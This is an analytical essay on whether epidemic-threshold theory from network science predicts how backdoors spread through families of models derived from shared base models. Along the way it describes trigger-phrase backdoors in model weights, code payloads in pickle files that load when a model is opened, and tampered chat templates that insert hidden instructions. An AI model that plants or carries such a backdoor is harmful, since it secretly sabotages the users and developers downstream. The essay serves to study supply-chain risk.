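# Do Epidemic Thresholds Apply to Backdoors Inherited from Shared Base Models?

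## How models descend from shared base models, and what an epidemic threshold is

Most people who use a language or image model in their own software download a finished model and adapt it, because training one from scratch takes enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hosting platforms let anyone upload a model, and anyone else can download it, change it and upload the result as a new model. A flaw in a popular model can therefore turn up in many of the models made from it, much as a disease passes from one person to the next. Epidemiology has a well-developed theory of when a disease spreads through a network and when it dies out, but it is less clear how much of that theory holds for AI models.

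Suppose a company releases a free language model that is good at writing code. Someone involved in its training has secretly made it write code with a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. It works normally on all other requests, so nobody notices. Within months, several thousand people have adapted the model, some to handle legal documents and others to make it fit on a laptop. A few of these adaptations become popular, and other people adapt those. How many of the models now in circulation write the same security hole when a request contains the phrase?

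The answer depends partly on the shape of the model family. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees from the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Only eighteen came directly from Granite, and the other 128 all descend from just two of those eighteen, mostly from one. If someone had planted a backdoor in the root of a family with this shape, and it had happened to disappear in those two models, their 128 descendants would also be clean.

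### What a derived model takes from its parent

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output for a given input. Whether a child model inherits a flaw in its parent's weights depends first on how the child's developers use those weights.

Some terms are needed for this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, call the original model the *base model* and whatever someone makes from it the *derived model*. The words are relative, since a derived model becomes a base model as soon as somebody adapts it. A *root base model* has no declared parent, and a *model family* is a root together with everything that people have made from it, directly or through other models. (Many guides also use "base model" for a model fresh from its first training on raw text, before anyone has tuned it for conversation.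 That is a different sense of the term.)

Descent on Hugging Face is self-reported. Uploaders can name a model's parent in a field on its description page, and the platform then classifies the link as one of the four types listed in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it.

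*Fine-tuning* means further training an existing model (the parent), usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. The resulting model (the child) has its own full set of weights, which is a modified copy of the parent's. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), common practice alters only a small fraction of the information in the parameters. Changing or deleting the parent's file afterwards does not affect the child.

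To make an *adapter*, a developer instead leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra parameters. The resulting file holds only those extra parameters. In a Hugging Face example, the file for one small model is about 6 megabytes, compared with roughly 700 for the full weights. Because the adapter can't work without its parent, the loading software reads the parent's name from the adapter's configuration file, fetches that model and then attaches the adapter, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes. An adapter therefore loads its parent by reference, and anyone who runs it also runs the parent's complete, unaltered weights.

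An adapter's reference to its parent also need not specify a version. The sample configuration files in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* leave the parent's revision blank, so the software downloads whatever the parent's owner currently has under that name. If the owner replaces the file, every such adapter will run on the new one, better or worse, after the next fresh download. Deleting the file can break the adapters, as Chen and colleagues note. An adapter's maker can avoid this dependence by merging the adapter into the parent's weights and publishing the result as an ordinary copy.

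*Quantizing* a model means storing its weights with fewer bits per number. Going from 32 bits to 16 halves the model's size, as Hugging Face's *Quantization* explains. A quantization tool reads the full-precision file and writes a smaller one, so the child is a rounded copy that can run without the original.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, without further training. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), MergeKit, a popular merging tool, loads each parent, pairs up the blocks of weights that have the same name and applies a rule that the user has picked. One rule blends the paired blocks, while another takes some layers whole from one parent and the rest from a different one. The child again holds its own weights, which are now a mixture of its parents' weights. Because a merged model has several parents, a family "tree" of models is not always a tree in the strict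 sense. In the family graphs that Laufer and colleagues drew, though, no line of descent loops back on itself.

### Three kinds of compromised model

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as the phrase in the made-up case. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study this threat in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*: an attacker supplies a backdoored model, and a well-meaning developer trains it further for some other purpose. The backdoor is in the weights, so an inspector has no suspicious line of code to find, and anyone who copies the weights copies the backdoor too. It may change as the model is adapted, because fine-tuning shifts the weights, quantizing rounds them and merging mixes them with those of other models.

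People often confuse malicious code in a model file with a backdoor, but it is closer to ordinary malware. Some file formats, especially Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes payloads that run during loading or when the model is in use and can, for example, give an attacker remote control of the machine. Formats that hold only weights, such as safetensors, prevent this by design, but they don't stop a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor consists of valid numbers.

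The malware also has its own route of inheritance. A developer who loads an infected pickle file in order to fine-tune the model runs the code on the spot. Saving the new weights then creates a fresh file, which would not normally contain the payload. Adapters are worse in this respect, because every user who loads one also loads the parent's file. What fine-tuned models do often take over is the risky format. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at 24 models that people had fine-tuned from one flagged parent and found that only four had moved to safetensors. (The security database they worked from has a "backdoor" category too, but it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, meaning the structure of its computation, and not planted behaviour in the weights.)

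The third kind is a tampered chat template. A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens, or text units, that a model expects, with markers for who said what. It is separate from the weights and, according to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, belongs with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, stores the template and the weights in the same file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines of code to chat templates. These lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, insert a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input. To a user, this looks just like a backdoor in the weights, although the weights are clean.

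Further training cannot alter a template, however. A developer either passes it on unchanged or replaces it. Replacement is common enough that two models with the same parent can use quite different templates, as two Mistral descendants in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* do. Developers can also copy a template to an unrelated model, using a function documented in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*.

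Of the three, the backdoor in the weights is the most comparable to a disease. It passes from parent model to child model, with some chance of being lost at each adaptation.

### Epidemic models and their threshold

Epidemiologists sort a population into groups and describe how people move between them. In the *SIR model*, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered, and recovered people are immune (or dead) and no longer catch or spread the disease. The *SIS model* has no immunity, so people who recover become susceptible again. An SIR epidemic therefore always ends, whereas an SIS disease can persist at a steady level (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014, *Epidemic processes in complex networks*).

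Both models have a *basic reproduction number*, R₀, which is the mean number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write it as β/γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person makes infecting contacts and γ is the rate of recovery. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that R₀ depends on the environment and people's behavior as well as on the germ. Any counterpart for AI models would have to reflect both how often people adapt a model and how persistent the backdoor is.

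Suppose a disease reaches a town of 10,000 people who mix at random. An infected person stays infectious for five days on average and infects 0.4 people a day, which gives R₀ = 0.4 × 5 = 2. One case leads to two, then four, then eight, but growth slows as susceptible people become scarce. Once half the town has caught the disease, each case produces just one more on average, and the number of infected people starts to fall. The share r of the town that has caught the disease by the end satisfies r = 1 − e^(−R₀r), a simple case of the formula that Huang and Morris derive. For R₀ = 2, r is about 80%, or 8,000 people.

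If people keep more distance, and an infected person infects only 0.16 others a day, R₀ falls to 0.8. An outbreak from a single case then dies out after infecting an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 people, including the first case.

In a city of a million, the disease reaches about 800,000 people with R₀ = 2, while the average outbreak with R₀ = 0.8 still reaches five. Between these two values, the outcome changes from a handful of cases, whatever the size of the population, to a fixed share of everybody. This change happens at the *epidemic threshold*, the infectiousness above which an outbreak from a small seed can reach a lasting share of a large network. In the well-mixed town, the threshold is R₀ = 1, or 0.2 infections a day.

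Even above the threshold, an outbreak may not take off, because the first case may recover before infecting anyone. In the standard random version of the model, with R₀ = 2, about half of all single introductions die out by chance. The threshold is the same for an SIS disease, but what happens above it differs. With R₀ = 2, about half the town would be infected at any given time, indefinitely.

### Three assumptions behind the comparison

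Random mixing is a poor description of most real networks, in which most nodes have few links and a small number of *hubs* have very many. In some epidemic models, hubs lower the threshold, and in very large networks they can lower it to zero, so that even a barely infectious disease can persist. Model families also have hubs, and the largest in Chen and colleagues' data has 32,497 models derived directly from it. If the classic result carries over to model families, a backdoor that rarely survives adaptation could still spread through a large part of a family, and making it somewhat less likely to survive would not stop it. Whether the result carries over depends on whether three features of the disease models have counterparts among AI models.

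When two people meet, either can infect the other, so a hub is unusually likely both to catch a disease and to pass it on. Model weights pass only from parent to child, and nothing the child's maker does to the child changes the parent. A popular root base model may have thousands of children but no declared parent, so the links through which it could infect others do not obviously expose it to infection. It needs checking whether hubs lower the epidemic threshold because they have many links or because those links work in both directions.

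Recovery is harder to translate. R₀ depends on how fast hosts infect others relative to how fast they recover, but a published model file stays the same until its owner replaces or withdraws it, and people can keep making new models from it until then. When fine-tuning happens to remove a backdoor, only the child model is clean and the parent still has it, which looks more like a failed transmission than a recovery. The closest equivalent to recovery is probably an owner repairing or removing an infected model. How often owners do this is an empirical question, and even when they do, copies that other people have already made stay infected.

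The SIS model also assumes that reinfection is possible, which the SIR model rules out. An AI model would be reinfected if someone cleaned it and later brought infected weights back in under the same name, for instance by merging a contaminated relative into the next version. Adapters fit the SIS model more closely, because an adapter's base model can go from infected to clean and back again as its owner uploads new files, without the adapter's maker doing anything.

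## Theory: why hubs lower the threshold in networks of mutual contact

In the well-mixed town of 10,000 people, anyone could infect anyone. Suppose instead that each resident meets only a fixed set of others, and that 9,000 residents have 3 contacts each while 1,000 have 33, for an average of 6. Network scientists call the number of links a node has its *degree*, k, and write P(k) for the share of nodes with degree k.

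Someone who picks a link at random and follows it to one end will probably reach a well-connected resident, because well-connected residents make up 10% of the town but hold 55% of the link ends. In general, the chance of reaching a node of degree k is kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. The mean degree of a node reached this way is therefore ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which in this town is 117/6 = 19.5. Since a disease travels along links, the people it reaches have about three times as many contacts as the average resident.

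### The mean-field threshold for SIS

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) worked out how hubs affect the threshold while trying to explain a puzzle about computer viruses. They had records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. The strains that took hold persisted for months (about 14 on average for some types), long after antivirus software was available, yet infected only a tiny fraction of computers. An ordinary threshold could explain this only if the infectiousness of one strain after another happened to lie just above it.

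Their method was a *mean-field* approximation, which treats all nodes of the same degree as interchangeable and ignores the exact pattern of links. Let λ be the rate at which an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour, in units where an infected node recovers at rate 1. Let ρₖ be the infected share of the nodes with degree k, and Θ the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. In the SIS model,

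dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

The first term is recovery. The second is new infection: a susceptible node has k links, and each leads to an infected node with probability Θ. When the infection has settled at a steady level, the two terms balance, which gives

ρₖ = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ)

Hubs are therefore infected more of the time than other nodes. But Θ itself depends on how many hubs have the infection, because links lead to hubs so often:

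Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρₖ

Θ = 0, meaning no infection anywhere, always solves these equations. To look for another solution, put the expression for ρₖ into the last line and divide both sides by Θ:

1 = (λ/⟨k⟩) Σ k²P(k) / (1 + λkΘ)

The right-hand side is largest when Θ is close to zero, where it equals λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and it shrinks as Θ grows. It can only come down to 1 at some positive Θ if it starts above 1. A lasting infection therefore requires

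λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

In the town with uneven contacts, this threshold is 6/117, or about 0.051. If every resident had exactly 6 contacts, it would be 6/36, or about 0.167. In a longer paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a network whose degrees are all fairly close to 6 and measured a threshold of 0.164. The hubs lower the threshold by more than two-thirds without changing the average number of contacts.

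One factor of k in ⟨k²⟩ comes from the first equation, where a node with more links is more likely to catch the infection. The other comes from the formula for Θ, where a node with more links is more likely to be the one passing it on. A resident with 33 contacts therefore adds 33 × 33 to the sum. Someone who could infect 33 people but catch the disease from only one would add roughly 33 × 1. A root base model has thousands of children but no parent, so it would add nothing.

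### Infinite networks and finite ones

Many real networks have degrees that roughly follow a power law, in which P(k) is proportional to k^(−α). A smaller exponent α means more and larger hubs. Nodes with degrees between k and 2k contribute an amount proportional to k^(3−α) to ⟨k²⟩. Each doubling of the degree therefore contributes more than the last if α is less than 3, and the same amount if α is exactly 3. In both cases, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as larger hubs join the network. The mean degree ⟨k⟩ stays finite as long as α is above 2, so for α above 2 and up to 3, the mean-field threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ falls to zero. If α is above 3, the contributions shrink with each doubling, so ⟨k²⟩ stays finite and the threshold stays above zero.

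When the threshold is zero, even a weak infection can persist, but it may remain very rare. For an exponent of 3, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is the smallest degree in the network. With m = 3, as in their simulations, the formula gives 7% of nodes at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.02, it gives about one node in nine million, or roughly one node in their largest simulated network, which had 8.5 million. They took this as the answer to the virus puzzle, since an infection can persist at a very low level without λ being finely tuned. This is plausible, but they assumed that viruses spread over a network like the Internet and did not measure the network that viruses actually used.

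The threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network. May and Lloyd (2001), in *Infection dynamics on scale-free networks*, showed that it also vanishes for SIR diseases, but noted that any finite network has a positive threshold, below which an infection can't spread widely. The largest hub in a finite network limits ⟨k²⟩. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how the SIS threshold shrinks as the network grows. With an exponent of 2.5, it is about N^(−1/3)/m for N nodes, and with an exponent of 3 it is about 2/(m ln N). For m = 3, these formulas give the following values.

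| Number of nodes | Threshold, exponent 2.5 | Threshold, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.072 |
| 1 million | 0.0033 | 0.048 |
| 100 million | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| Any, if all nodes had the same degree | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The threshold depends strongly on the exponent. With an exponent of 2.5, a network of a million nodes has a threshold about thirty times lower than a network with the same average degree and no hubs. With an exponent of 3, the threshold is only about three or four times lower, and adding more nodes hardly changes the difference.

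### SIR as percolation

For SIR diseases, an early mean-field derivation, by Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani in *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, gave the same threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. This is slightly too low. A newly infected node caught the disease through one of its links, and the neighbour at the other end is already infected or immune, so only k − 1 links remain through which it can infect anyone. The mean number of onward links is then (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, and the corrected threshold, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues set out in their review, is

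⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

For the town, that is 6/111, or 0.054. The correction makes little difference in networks with large hubs, and it doesn't change the main conclusion, because the threshold is still zero in an infinite network with an exponent of 3 or less.

Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derived the same expression in a way that is easier to picture. Let T be the probability that an infected node infects a given neighbour before recovering. In SIR, each link can transmit the disease at most once, so we can decide the outcomes at random before the outbreak, keeping each link with probability T and deleting the rest. An outbreak will then infect exactly the nodes that its starting node can still reach through the remaining links. Physicists call this *percolation*, after the question of whether water can seep all the way through a porous rock.

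If T is small, the surviving links form only small, separate clusters, so every outbreak is small. Above a critical T, one giant cluster contains a fraction of the network that does not shrink toward zero as the network grows. A node reached by a surviving link has (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ other links on average, and a fraction T of these survive. The giant cluster appears when the average number of surviving further links, T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, exceeds 1, so the critical T is ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

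In the town, a person infected by a contact has 18.5 other contacts on average. If T is 5%, that person infects an average of 0.925 others, and Newman's formula gives a mean outbreak size of 1 + 0.05 × 6/(1 − 0.925) = 5 people, including the first case. If T rises to 6%, the average rises to 1.11, and an outbreak can reach a sizeable part of the town.

Strictly, this threshold is a probability, while λ is a rate. If infected nodes recover at a constant rate, T = λ/(1 + λ), and the exact SIR threshold for λ is ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − 2⟨k⟩), or 0.057 for the town. The probability is more useful for AI models because experimenters can measure its nearest counterpart without knowing contact or recovery rates. That counterpart is the *survival probability* s, the chance that a derived model still carries its parent's backdoor.

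Newman tested the theory on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes, with degrees following a power law of exponent 2 up to a cutoff. For a cutoff at around 10 links, he predicted a critical T of 0.329 and measured 0.32. A well-mixed model in which each case infects the same average number of people would give 0.558.

If some people stay infectious for much longer than others, the links around one person do not transmit independently, because someone who is ill for longer is likely to infect more contacts. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that percolation with independent links then isn't an exact description of SIR. It still gives the right threshold, mean outbreak size below the threshold and final size of an epidemic above it.

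Hubs also lower the threshold only if having many links does not make each link much less infectious. Newman considered a disease in which T is inversely proportional to the infected person's number of contacts, as if each person had a fixed amount of infectiousness to share out. No epidemic is then possible, however many contacts people have. This exception is unlikely to apply to model families, because every download of a base model is a complete copy, no matter how popular the model is.

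### Why a hub matters more when it can be reinfected

Mean-field theory predicts a positive threshold for both SIS and SIR when the exponent is above 3, but this prediction is wrong for SIS on a fixed network.

The mean-field calculation uses only the degrees, so it in effect assumes that the network constantly rewires itself while each node keeps its number of links. An alternative calculation uses the actual links, recorded in a table called the *adjacency matrix*, with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. While infections are rare, a node's probability of infection falls through recovery and rises by λ times the sum of its neighbours' probabilities. Infection can grow only if λ is greater than 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. This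 *eigenvalue rule* is an approximation, but it is rigorous in one direction. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, an SIS infection with λ below 1/Λ always dies out quickly.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, combined the rule that the threshold is 1/Λ with a known result for power-law networks, in which Λ is approximately the larger of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and √K, where K is the degree of the largest hub. For exponents below 2.5, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is larger, and the rule agrees with mean-field theory. Above 2.5, √K is larger, and the threshold becomes 1/√K. The largest hub's degree grows with the network, so the SIS threshold falls to zero at any exponent, even where ⟨k²⟩ is finite.

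They explained the square root with a *star graph*, in which a single hub has K neighbours, or leaves, that have no other links. An infected hub infects about λK leaves before it recovers. Each of those leaves has a probability of about λ of reinfecting the hub before it recovers. On average, the leaves therefore reinfect the hub about λK × λ = λ²K times, and the infection sustains itself if this number exceeds 1, or equivalently if λ exceeds 1/√K.

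At λ = 0.01, a hub with 10,000 leaves infects about 100 of them. Each of those has a 1% chance of infecting it back, so on average one does, which is just enough for the infection to replace itself. At λ = 0.02, in Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's equations, the hub is infected about 75% of the time, although only 1.5% of the leaves are infected at any one moment. Each leaf is unlikely to reinfect the hub, but there are so many leaves that one nearly always does.

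If the base model with 32,497 direct derived models were the centre of such a star, the threshold λ would be only about 0.0055. But the calculation requires leaves to infect the hub, and a fine-tuned model cannot alter its parent.

In a larger network, the hub's neighbours have other neighbours, so an infected hub is a permanent source of infection for the rest of the network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated this on networks with an exponent of 3.5. When the largest hub had fewer than 1/λ² links, about as many nodes were infected as on an isolated star of the same size. With larger hubs, the number of infected nodes eventually grew in proportion to the size of the network.

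In SIR, a hub can have the disease only once. It may infect many neighbours, but they can't reinfect it, so the outbreak continues only if they infect others further out. Some researchers had argued that the eigenvalue rule holds for every kind of epidemic. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this with SIR simulations on networks of three sizes with an exponent of 4.5. Mean-field theory predicted a threshold of about 0.31 at every size, while the eigenvalue rule predicted one that fell from 0.112 to 0.080 to 0.057 as the networks grew. The simulations agreed much better with mean-field theory, and the threshold did not shrink towards zero. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured that hubs remove the threshold on any large fixed network with unlimited degrees if the disease can settle at a steady level, as in SIS, but only when the exponent is 3 or less if it can't.

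### The dispute over distant hubs

A hub can stay infected without causing an epidemic, since the hub and its neighbours may be a tiny part of a large network. With exponents above 3, large hubs are rare and usually far apart. Two groups of physicists argued that the infection would then stay close to the hubs and slowly die out, and that a widespread infection would still require λ to exceed a positive threshold.

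Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that hubs do not need to be neighbours to reinfect each other, because the infection can travel along a chain of ordinary nodes. The infection rarely gets all the way along such a chain, and the time one hub takes to infect another grows exponentially with the distance between them. But distances in a random network grow only with the logarithm of its size, N, so this time grows only as a power of N. A hub and its neighbours stay infected for a time that grows exponentially with the hub's degree, and the largest degree itself grows as a power of N. In a big enough network, hubs therefore stay infected for far longer than they take to reinfect one another.

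In their *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013), Lee, Shim and Noh accepted the mechanism but doubted that it was strong enough. They calculated that it sustains infection only in nodes with more than about ln N links, and that the share of the network made up of these nodes and their neighbours falls to zero as the network grows. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2014) conceded that this follows from their simplified equation, which does not count infections in the chains of nodes between hubs. But those nodes have to catch the infection to pass it on, and when they are counted, the infected share of the network no longer falls to zero as the network grows. In new simulations with an exponent of 4, the infected share levelled off in larger networks, at values of λ where Lee and colleagues' argument implied that it should keep falling.

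Mathematicians, who call the SIS model the *contact process*, have since settled the question. Every SIS infection in a finite network eventually dies out, so they study how long it lasts. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, had already proved that for any exponent above 3 and any positive λ, an infection that starts at every node keeps a positive share of nodes infected for a time that grows almost exponentially with the size of the network. Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*, then proved that an infection lasts that long at every positive λ whenever the share of nodes with a given degree falls more slowly than exponentially as the degree rises, as in any power law. If the share falls exponentially or faster, there is a positive threshold.

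These proofs start with every node infected, so they concern whether an infection persists, not whether a single case is likely to start an epidemic. The infected share can also be extremely small. By Chatterjee and Durrett's bounds, which Pastor-Satorras and colleagues quote, halving a small λ in a network with an exponent of 4 cuts the infected share by a factor of roughly 8 to 32.

Bhamidi and colleagues proved the same criterion for random family trees, in which each node has a random number of children. According to *Subcritical epidemics on random graphs* (2022), an infection that starts at the root of such a tree can persist at any positive λ if the numbers of children vary widely enough. A tree shape alone therefore doesn't restore the threshold, though in these trees children can infect their parents.

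Even brief immunity shortens the time that infection can last around a hub. In the SIRS model, a recovered node is immune for a while before it becomes susceptible again. Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras (2015), in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks*, compared how long a hub and its neighbours stay infected with how long one hub takes to infect another. While a hub is immune, its infected neighbours recover, and if they all recover before the immunity ends, none is left to reinfect the hub. Even thousands of neighbours do not take very long to recover. The time that infection lasts around a hub therefore grows only as a power of the hub's degree, instead of exponentially as it does without immunity.

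For exponents above 3, they found that temporary immunity restores a positive threshold, although it may appear only in very large networks if the immunity is short. For exponents below 3, large hubs are so close together that they reinfect each other in time to sustain the infection, and the threshold still vanishes. Simulations on two real networks fitted this pattern. In Gowalla, a social network of 196,591 users with an exponent of about 2.4, the duration of immunity had almost no effect on the threshold, which stayed close to the eigenvalue rule's value of 0.0059. In a network of 334,863 products that Amazon customers bought together, with an exponent of about 3.5, longer immunity raised the threshold.

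### What the result needs

The claim that hubs can lower the threshold to zero depends on several properties of the network and the infection:

- Links that carry infection both ways. Every derivation above uses the same links as routes into a node and as routes out of it. In *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003), Newman notes that computer viruses normally spread over directed networks, where a link works in only one direction, so the theory may not fit even the viruses that inspired it. Model families don't meet this condition.
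- Hubs that can catch the infection as well as pass it on. A network of one-way links could still meet this condition if the nodes with the most outgoing links also had many incoming ones, but a root base model has none.
- A fixed network, for the SIS result at exponents above 3. If contacts change quickly, as they often do among people, mean-field theory applies and the threshold is positive. Model families probably meet this condition better than human populations do, because a finished derived model keeps the parents it was made from.
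- Repeated reinfection, also for the SIS result at exponents above 3. If recovery brings lasting immunity, or even temporary immunity in a large enough network, the threshold vanishes only for exponents of 3 or less.

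## Theory: inheritance in a family tree of models

Except with adapters, a backdoor can pass only from a parent model to its child, and it has only one chance to do so, when somebody makes the child. Physicists have worked out how one-way links affect an epidemic threshold, and mathematicians have studied inheritance in growing family trees, though neither group was studying AI models.

### Hubs that send but cannot receive

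Some of the earliest epidemic models of computer viruses used one-way links. In Kephart and White's 1991 model, described by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, a link from one computer to another means that the first can infect the second. Kephart and White gave every computer roughly the average number of links, ⟨k⟩, and found a threshold of 1/⟨k⟩. Their model has no hubs, so this threshold doesn't include the lowering effect hubs can have.

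Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, allowed for hubs. A node in a directed network has two degrees: kᵢₙ, the number of links through which it can catch an infection, and kₒᵤₜ, the number through which it can pass one on. For an AI model, these are its number of parents and its number of direct derived models. Anyone who follows a random link forwards will reach a given node with a probability proportional to its kᵢₙ, so the node at the end has ⟨kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ⟩/⟨k⟩ outgoing links on average. If each link transmits with probability s, an infected node infects more than one other on average when

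s⟨kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1

This is the condition for a cascade to reach a large part of a random directed network. It resembles the condition for mutual contact, with kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ in place of k².

The difference is easy to see in the town of 10,000. Suppose that every contact now works in one direction only, and that 9,000 residents can each infect 3 people while the other 1,000 can each infect 33. The average is still 6. What happens depends on who can infect the 1,000 hubs:

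- If each hub can catch the disease from 33 people and everyone else from 3, the ratio ⟨kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ⟩/⟨k⟩ is 19.5, and the critical s is 5%.
- If everybody can catch it from 6 people, the ratio is 6, and the critical s is 17%. This is also Kephart and White's answer.
- If nobody can infect a hub, and all the incoming links go to the other 9,000 residents, the ratio is 3, and the critical s is 33%.

Each hub can infect 33 people in all three cases. But when hubs can't catch the disease, they don't affect the threshold, which then depends only on the number of people an ordinary resident can infect, which is 3.

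Hubs still affect how big an outbreak gets, even when nobody can infect them. Suppose s is 30% in the town where this is the case. Each ordinary case then causes 0.9 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with an ordinary resident reaches about 10 people in total. An outbreak that starts with a hub reaches about 100, because the hub infects ten people and each of them starts an outbreak of about ten. Root base models are hubs of this kind, since they can infect other models but can't be infected by them.

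One-way links don't always protect a network, however. Schwartz and colleagues showed that if in-degree and out-degree are independent and both follow power laws with exponents above 2, the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩, which stays above zero. If the two degrees match in even a fixed fraction of nodes, the threshold can fall to zero. With equal exponents, this happens when they are 3 or below, as in networks of mutual contact. Pages on the University of Notre Dame's website averaged about 4.6 links in each direction. With independent degrees, ⟨kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ⟩ would have been about 21, but Schwartz and colleagues measured about 200, which lowers the critical s from 22% to about 2%.

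The same thing could happen in model families only if some models had huge numbers of parents. But an ordinary fine-tuned model has one parent, and a merged model has a few. If no model has more than m parents, then kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ is at most m times kₒᵤₜ, so the ratio is at most m and the critical s can't fall below 1/m. With at most two parents per model, the critical s is at least 50%, even if the most popular base model has a million children.

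One-way transmission also makes the chance that one random case starts an epidemic differ from the share of the population that the epidemic infects. The two are equal in simple SIR models on networks where contact is mutual. Meyers, Newman and Pourbohloul studied this difference for hospitals in *Predicting epidemics on directed contact networks*. A sick person may infect a nurse at a clinic, but the nurse would never have met that person otherwise, so the link works in one direction. The chance of an epidemic depends on how many nodes can reach a large part of the network, while its size depends on how many nodes an infection can reach. In a model family, the two can differ greatly. A backdoor in the root may reach thousands of models, but a backdoor in a randomly chosen model will usually reach few or none, since most models in a bushy tree have no children.

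### Why no infection can circulate

The SIS result requires both large hubs and a way for the infection to return to nodes that have recovered. The infection can return even if every link is one-way, because the links can form a loop. On Twitter, for example, A can follow B, B can follow C and C can follow A.

In *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) examined how much the direction of links matters for SIS. They gradually replaced two-way links with one-way links, keeping the average number of links in each direction the same, and took the threshold to be about 1/Λ, the eigenvalue rule. In a random network of 1,000 nodes with about 14 links each way, their formula gives a Λ of about 14.8 when every link is two-way and 13.8 when every link is one-way. The threshold therefore rises only from 0.068 to 0.072, which is hardly any protection, though these networks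 still had plenty of loops.

A family tree of models has no cycles, because a parent has to exist before its child. If we list the models in order of creation, every link goes from an earlier model to a later one. All the 1s in the adjacency matrix are then on one side of its diagonal, and every eigenvalue of such a matrix is zero.

The second power of an adjacency matrix counts the two-step routes between nodes, the third power counts the three-step routes, and so on. A network with a loop has routes of every length, because a route can go round the loop any number of times. IBM's Granite family is five generations deep, so it has no six-step routes, and the sixth power of its matrix is all zeros. Any eigenvalue of the matrix, raised to the sixth power, is an eigenvalue of that zero matrix, so every eigenvalue must be zero.

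With Λ = 0, the threshold 1/Λ is infinite, so no infection rate is high enough for an SIS infection to sustain itself. If infected models could recover, nothing could reinfect the root once it had recovered. Its children would then recover for good, with no infected parent to reinfect them, and the infection would die out one generation after another. The star with 32,497 leaves has no finite threshold, although its threshold would be only 0.0055 if the leaves could infect the hub.

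A backdoor can still be around for years, but only because infected files mostly stay as they are.

The absence of loops is fairly fragile protection. According to *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), an infinitesimal fraction of two-way links in a power-law network is enough to form a large group of nodes that can all reach one another. Weights can't flow back up a family tree, but text from a derived model might end up in the training data of a later base model, a possible route for reinfection.

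The cascade condition also loses much of its meaning in a family tree. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* describes a transition at which three large groups of nodes appear together: those that can all reach one another, those that can reach this first group, and those that the first group can reach. In a family without loops, no two models can reach each other, so the first group can't exist.

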